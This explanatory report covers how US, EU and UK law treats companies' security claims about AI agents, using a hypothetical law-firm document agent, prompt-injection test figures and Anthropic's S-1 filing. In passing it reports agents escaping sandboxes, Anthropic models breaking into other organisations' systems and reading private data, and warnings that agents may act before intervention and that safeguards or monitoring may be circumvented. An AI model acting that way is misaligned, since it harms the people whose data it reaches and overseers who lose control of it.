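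In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. Holland & Knight report that under the proposal a wrong answer is not necessarily deceptive, but a company can deceive people by misstating how likely wrong answers are. By the same reasoning, a developer could sell an agent that sometimes follows hidden instructions, as long as the developer did not understate how often this happens. However, the proposal concerns accuracy and does not clearly address prompt injection.

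### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of AI companies and declined to comment further, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Confirming an investigation is not an accusation of lawbreaking, and the spokesperson did not say whether the FTC is examining the companies' advertising, their security practices or both.

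Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece published two days later, that the investigation reportedly includes METR, which evaluates AI models, and covers consumer data, safety controls on agents, and agents that escaped their sandboxes. If so, the FTC could consider an unfairness charge even where no company had advertised the sandbox.

On 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do, and objected to language that treats agents like people and so shifts responsibility away from companies. He said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need unalterable logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. Such logs would help a company defend itself, but a chairman's remark at a conference does not create a legal duty to keep them.

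### Four claims about the document agent

Suppose a developer advertises the firm's document agent to other law firms. In the developer's own tests, the gateway blocked all 15,000 unapproved emails, and an attacker got the agent to request a forbidden email in 3 of 100 scenarios. An outside laboratory has tested only last year's model, without the agent's tools. The assessments below apply the FTC's published policy to these invented facts and are not legal advice.

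The phrase "industry-leading security" is probably puffery on its own. It becomes a comparison that needs evidence when it appears beside a chart of competitors' attack success rates, and it may imply that safeguards work when it appears beside a list of them. The FTC challenged IntelliVision's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. Vague wording may protect a seller in a contract dispute, but it offers less protection in a deceptive marketing case because the FTC considers the overall impression.

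The claim **"A person approves every external email"** is objective, and the 15,000 blocked emails are a fair start towards a reasonable basis for it, provided customers get the tested configuration and no other outbound route is open. The greater danger is that customers will misunderstand the claim. A law firm could reasonably think that somebody reads each email, when the product lets a user approve 200 with one click. The developer can fix this by adding "one approval can cover several emails" beside the claim.

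The claim "Independently tested for prompt injection" is literally true if a laboratory ran such tests, but a buyer would expect them to cover the agent on sale. If the laboratory tested an older model without tools, leaving that out is likely to mislead. Naming the model and date would help, though a buyer might then find the test much less persuasive.

The developer's own results contradict the claim that its gateway "blocks 100% of prompt injections." The developer might reply that the gateway stopped the three forbidden emails, so the attacks failed. But a buyer would probably take the claim to cover every effect of hidden text, including a misstated settlement offer. By the rule of three, even a perfect score in 100 scenarios would leave room for a failure rate of about 3%. The developer could support the claim "Our gateway blocked all 15,000 unapproved emails in our tests."

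### The EU and the UK

EU law has separate rules for advertising to consumers and to businesses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers from false or deceptive claims that are likely to affect their decisions. It also bans displaying a quality mark without permission. An advertisement to law firms would come under a 2006 directive on misleading advertising, and member states can adopt stricter rules than that directive requires. Under both directives, a court or authority can require the company to produce evidence for its factual claims and can treat the claims as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. The FTC's rule is stricter about timing, because the company must have its evidence before it advertises.

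Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court. Separate regulations from 2008 prohibit misleading advertising to businesses. The closest UK equivalent to the FTC's rule on evidence is the advertising industry's code, which requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, including in advertisements to businesses. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, cannot impose fines, but it can publish its rulings and tell companies to withdraw advertisements.

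## What do companies state in official filings, and who checks it?

Some laws require companies to make statements about risk or security. In the US, a company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about its risks. In the EU, software companies will soon have to declare that their products meet security requirements. Companies can be penalized for false statements in these documents, but usually nobody outside the company tests the product before the document takes effect.

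### What investors have to be told

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and lists "risk factors", the things most likely to make the investment lose value. Once listed, the company updates this information in its annual and quarterly reports.

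A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Leaving something out also counts as a misstatement if it makes another statement misleading. If a registration statement contains a material misstatement, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. For most other public statements, they have to prove intent or recklessness.

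These rules encourage companies to warn about risks, because investors may sue over a serious risk that a company left out but hardly ever sue over a warning about something that never happened. Marketing departments have the opposite incentive, so a company may tell customers that its agent asks before acting and tell investors that the agent could do damage before anyone can stop it. Both statements can be true, because the first describes how the agent normally works and the second describes what could go wrong.

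A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2024, the IT company Unisys paid a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that it had described cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. The same year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $350 million to investors who had sued because its quarterly reports did not mention a flaw it had found in the social network Google+.

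SEC staff read a registration statement and send the company questions, but they don't test its products. The sale can go ahead once the SEC declares the statement "effective", but every prospectus must say that the SEC has not vouched for its accuracy. Accountants audit the financial statements, not the risk factors. The banks that sell the shares can also be liable for misstatements, so they investigate the company, but no rule requires them to test its agent by attacking it.

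### Anthropic's prospectus and its product pages

Several frontier developers now have public prospectuses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared it effective on 18 November. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), sold shares in June. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI does not plan to sell shares publicly until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

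NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* quotes Anthropic's S-1 filing as saying that agents could "delete or modify data", break into other systems or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible". Anthropic also warns in the filing that safeguards such as classifiers and monitoring may be circumvented, out of date or accidentally switched off, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

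By contrast, Anthropic's product page for Claude Code in 2025 had a question about whether it was secure. Anthropic answered "Yes" and explained that the agent ran locally and asked for permission before changing files or running commands. The `ping` flaw showed that some commands could run without permission. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 later that year, it described the model as harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model. The launch post also included attack success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark, which gave customers more information than the plain "Yes" had.

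Microsoft also describes AI differently in its annual report and in a product launch post. The fiscal 2024 report warned that AI algorithms and training methods may be flawed, and that poor development or deployment, by Microsoft or others, could cause harm and keep products from working as intended. The 2026 launch post for the Agent Governance Toolkit promised "deterministic" enforcement and coverage of all ten OWASP risks. The annual report does not name the toolkit or describe any particular gap, so it cannot replace the toolkit's own list of limitations.

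A buyer therefore can't assume that a filing gives an honest account of a product's security. Risk factors rarely give a product version, a configuration or a failure rate, and a company can warn of the same failure whether it expects it once a year or once a century. The length of the risk factors also means little. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that they take up 93 of 335 pages in Anthropic's filing and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, an expert on share offerings told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public.

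Statements about the past are more useful. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that one had gained administrator access, changed settings and read somebody's private information. A buyer who reads this knows that such a failure has happened and can ask specific questions about it.

Anthropic's contracts cap what it owes a customer. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the filing's warning to investors that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient". Anthropic evidently does not assume that the cap will hold in every case, although a customer would still have to persuade a court to set it aside.

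The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that even the prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". The post says the company wants to sound as normal as possible and treats keeping models under control as a routine problem. This is one commentator's reading, but it fits the incentives, since a company selling shares wants to attract buyers as well as protect itself from lawsuits.

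### The case over SolarWinds' security page

The SEC has also sued a company over a security page written for customers. In late 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks. The US government linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

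SolarWinds told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. In its complaint, the SEC alleged that employees knew these claims were false, that many of them had administrator rights they did not need, and that one password was "solarwinds123".

In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the claim about the Security Statement continue.

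| What the SEC challenged | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Security Statement, on access and passwords | Claim could continue |
| Blog posts, podcasts and press releases praising the company's security | Dismissed as puffery |
| Risk factors in the company's filings | Dismissed, because they warned of cyberattacks clearly enough |
| First reports to investors after the discovery | Dismissed, because they were adequate given what the company knew at the time |

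SolarWinds wrote the page for customers, but the judge held that investors could also read it and that it was part of the information they used to value the company. A listed company that sells agents could face the same argument over a page saying "a person approves every external email". Such a specific claim is more useful to buyers but also easier to challenge, as in contract law.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. At that stage the judge had to assume the SEC's allegations were true, and the case never went to trial. On 20 November 2025, the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case without any penalty and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Shareholders had already obtained a $26 million settlement in a separate lawsuit, so a company can still have to pay investors even if the SEC doesn't penalize it.

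### The AI cases of 2026

The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). It then announced three within five weeks.

| Defendant and date | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|
| GenesisAI, 26 August | Its marketplace for AI models was never commercially viable, and its customer waiting list did not exist |
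| Cryptoaiml, 29 September | It advertised AI trading signals with 98% accuracy but had no genuine trading platform and made no trades |
| TSAI Pro, 29 September | It offered to rent investors AI trading bots that did not exist |

GenesisAI settled, and its former chief executive agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up $50,000 plus interest. The other two cases were still in court in early November.

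According to the SEC, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro were simply thefts that used AI to attract victims. The GenesisAI case was about revenue, valuation and demand. None of the three cases concerned a real product with overstated security. They show that the SEC will act on invented facts, but give little indication of how it would treat a working agent whose developer called it "sandboxed" without checking.

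In an older but more relevant case, the SEC settled in January 2025 with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders still needed human help. The product existed, but Presto had exaggerated how well it worked without people. A claim that an agent resists attacks without human supervision could be false in the same way.

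Private lawsuits may be a more important check on what companies state in filings. Legal 500 reports that investors have filed more AI-related class actions each year, some over statements about what a company's technology can do. But only investors can sue under securities laws. If a law firm's AI agent leaks a client's document, the client has no claim under those laws, however misleading the developer's prospectus was.

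### When a framework is a product under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. Agent frameworks nearly always do, so whether the Act applies to one depends mostly on how its developer supplies it.

Under the Act, a framework sold for installation on customers' machines is a product. An agent that customers use only through a website is normally a service, which the Act doesn't cover. If the developer also supplies a desktop app that can't work without the developer's servers, the processing on those servers counts as part of the product.

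Free software is outside the Act unless somebody supplies it as a commercial activity, for example by using it to sell other services. Many agent frameworks are free to download but come from companies that sell hosting or support for them, so whether the Act covers them will depend on the details. An organisation, such as a foundation, that supports an open-source project intended for commercial use but doesn't sell it can be a "steward", with lighter duties and no fines.

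Developers of covered products must assess the security risks and meet a list of requirements in light of that assessment. Two of these could be difficult for agents to meet. The product must have a secure default configuration, which would be hard to reconcile with a framework that allows every action until somebody loads a policy. It must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. No agent could meet a literal reading of this requirement, because every developer knows that language models can follow injected instructions. Regulators are unlikely to read it so literally, since the Act ties its requirements to the product's risks, but no court has settled how much susceptibility to prompt injection is acceptable.

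The developer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the statement that the named product meets the Act's requirements. The declaration lists any standards the developer applied and any outside body that took part in the assessment. It doesn't include test results, which belong in the technical documentation. Authorities can demand that documentation, but customers normally can't see it.

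The product's main function determines whether the developer can do the assessment itself. A "notified body" is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software, probably including most agent frameworks | The developer |
| "Important" products of class I, such as browsers and password managers | The developer, if it follows an official EU standard or certification scheme; otherwise a notified body |
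| "Important" products of class II, such as firewalls and the software that runs virtual machines or containers | A notified body, or an EU certification scheme |
| Free and open-source software in either "important" class | The developer, if it publishes the technical documentation |

A browser with a built-in agent could face stricter rules than a framework that controls the customer's existing browser, even though an attacker could misuse either. A company that sells a sandbox as a separate product would probably need an outside assessment, but a framework that only includes someone else's sandbox would not. The firm's mail gateway might count as a firewall because it restricts what can leave the network.

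Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The remaining duties, including the declaration, start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security requirements, and €5 million or 1% for misleading an authority or notified body.

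### When it is part of a high-risk AI system

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, so the same framework can be part of a high-risk system in one company and not in another. A system can be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses such as choosing between job applicants, or under Annex I, which lists laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, where AI may control safety.

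The recruiter's CV-scoring system would be high-risk. The law firm's document agent probably would not, because the entry on legal work covers courts and dispute resolution, not a firm summarising its own documents.

The main duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. A framework's developer is then a supplier, and must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, so a provider that builds on a free and open-source framework may have to sign a declaration about software whose developer isn't required to help it.

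Three articles matter most for agents:

| Article | What the system must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, records | Log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Which records would settle a particular claim |
| 14, human oversight | Let the people in charge understand its limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, and override or stop it | How well they must understand it, and how anyone would check |
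| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an "appropriate" level of each, with measures against inputs designed to make the model fail | How often an attack may succeed |

Article 15 seems to cover prompt injection, since hidden instructions are inputs of this kind. But a provider could report an attack success rate of 0.2% or 5% and call either one appropriate. Article 14 would make it harder to defend a page that encourages people to approve 200 emails with one click, because the provider has to consider people's tendency to over-rely on the system.

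For most uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own system and signs the declaration of conformity without any outside body. For biometric identification and similar uses, a notified body (an outside assessor) must take part unless the provider applies official standards in full. Products under Annex I follow the rules for their own sector, which often require an outside assessment. If a system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that Act's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

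The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A developer who calls an agent "AI Act compliant" today may mean only that they expect it to meet requirements that don't yet apply.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

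| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same group |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
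| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own published framework. The state's attorney general enforces the law, but no official has to approve the framework or test the model first. A developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

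Illinois's SB 315 is similar but appears to go further than the other two by requiring independent audits. The value of such an audit depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework may find full compliance even if the framework is weak.

These rules don't cover most developers of agent frameworks, because they have never trained a model large enough to qualify. A start-up that builds a framework on Claude or GPT models has no duties under SB 53, even if its agent can access thousands of companies' mailboxes. The law covers OpenAI and Anthropic because of the models they train, not because they also publish agent software.

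Even their published documents would rarely help the firm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition includes a model that carries out a cyberattack on that scale without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes its developer's control. A leaked settlement offer is far below the threshold, and so is almost every prompt injection that researchers have described.

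### Can the checker see enough?

An outside checker may lack the access needed to judge what a company has filed. For each of 21 laws, standards and voluntary codes, Seth and Sankarapu estimated how much access its evidence requires, then compared this with what independent evaluators such as METR could usually get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The levels of access run from using a model through its normal interface, to reading its documentation, to examining its internal activity, to examining its complete weights and training data.

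| Rating | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Evaluators can check some claims now, but not others | 1 (Singapore's AI Verify) |
| Amber | Evaluators could check part of what is claimed, with special access | 16 |
| Red | The necessary access is not in use at scale | 3 |
| No rating | A UN resolution | 1 |

The three red ratings went to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore did best because AI Verify mostly covers things that tests can measure, such as bias or robustness to specified inputs.

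These ratings are the researchers' judgement, as they acknowledge, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal text itself. Some of the ratings are hard to follow. SB 53 and South Korea's AI law presume the same kinds of access, yet one is rated red and the other amber. The reason given for SB 53's rating is that its reports imply a developer can show that there are no hidden objectives, which tests alone can't do. But the law requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, not to certify that no such risk exists. The paper also wrongly describes SB 53 as having no civil penalties.

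The inventory leaves out access that the law can compel. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand a provider's documentation and, if testing has not settled whether a high-risk system complies, its source code. This would be enough for the firm's gateway, because a competent inspector could read the approval check and test it. Source code would reveal much less about a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Authorities also have to choose to use these powers, because neither EU law requires them to inspect every product that comes with a declaration.

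The main finding seems sound for claims about the model itself. Even if the disputed amber ratings changed, no law or code in the inventory would match its evidence to the available access for every claim it covers. Evaluators may get more access than they had in 2025. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its filing that it stands by its commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company, though they would still depend on what the company lets them see and publish.

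Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which the developer makes one narrow claim, for example that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would back it with evidence from inside the model, including a probe that recognises such requests. An independent verifier would repeat the analysis on protected hardware, without being able to copy the model, and publish the result even if the evidence did not hold up. Somebody other than the developer would set the pass marks in advance. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models, which are the ones SB 53 covers.
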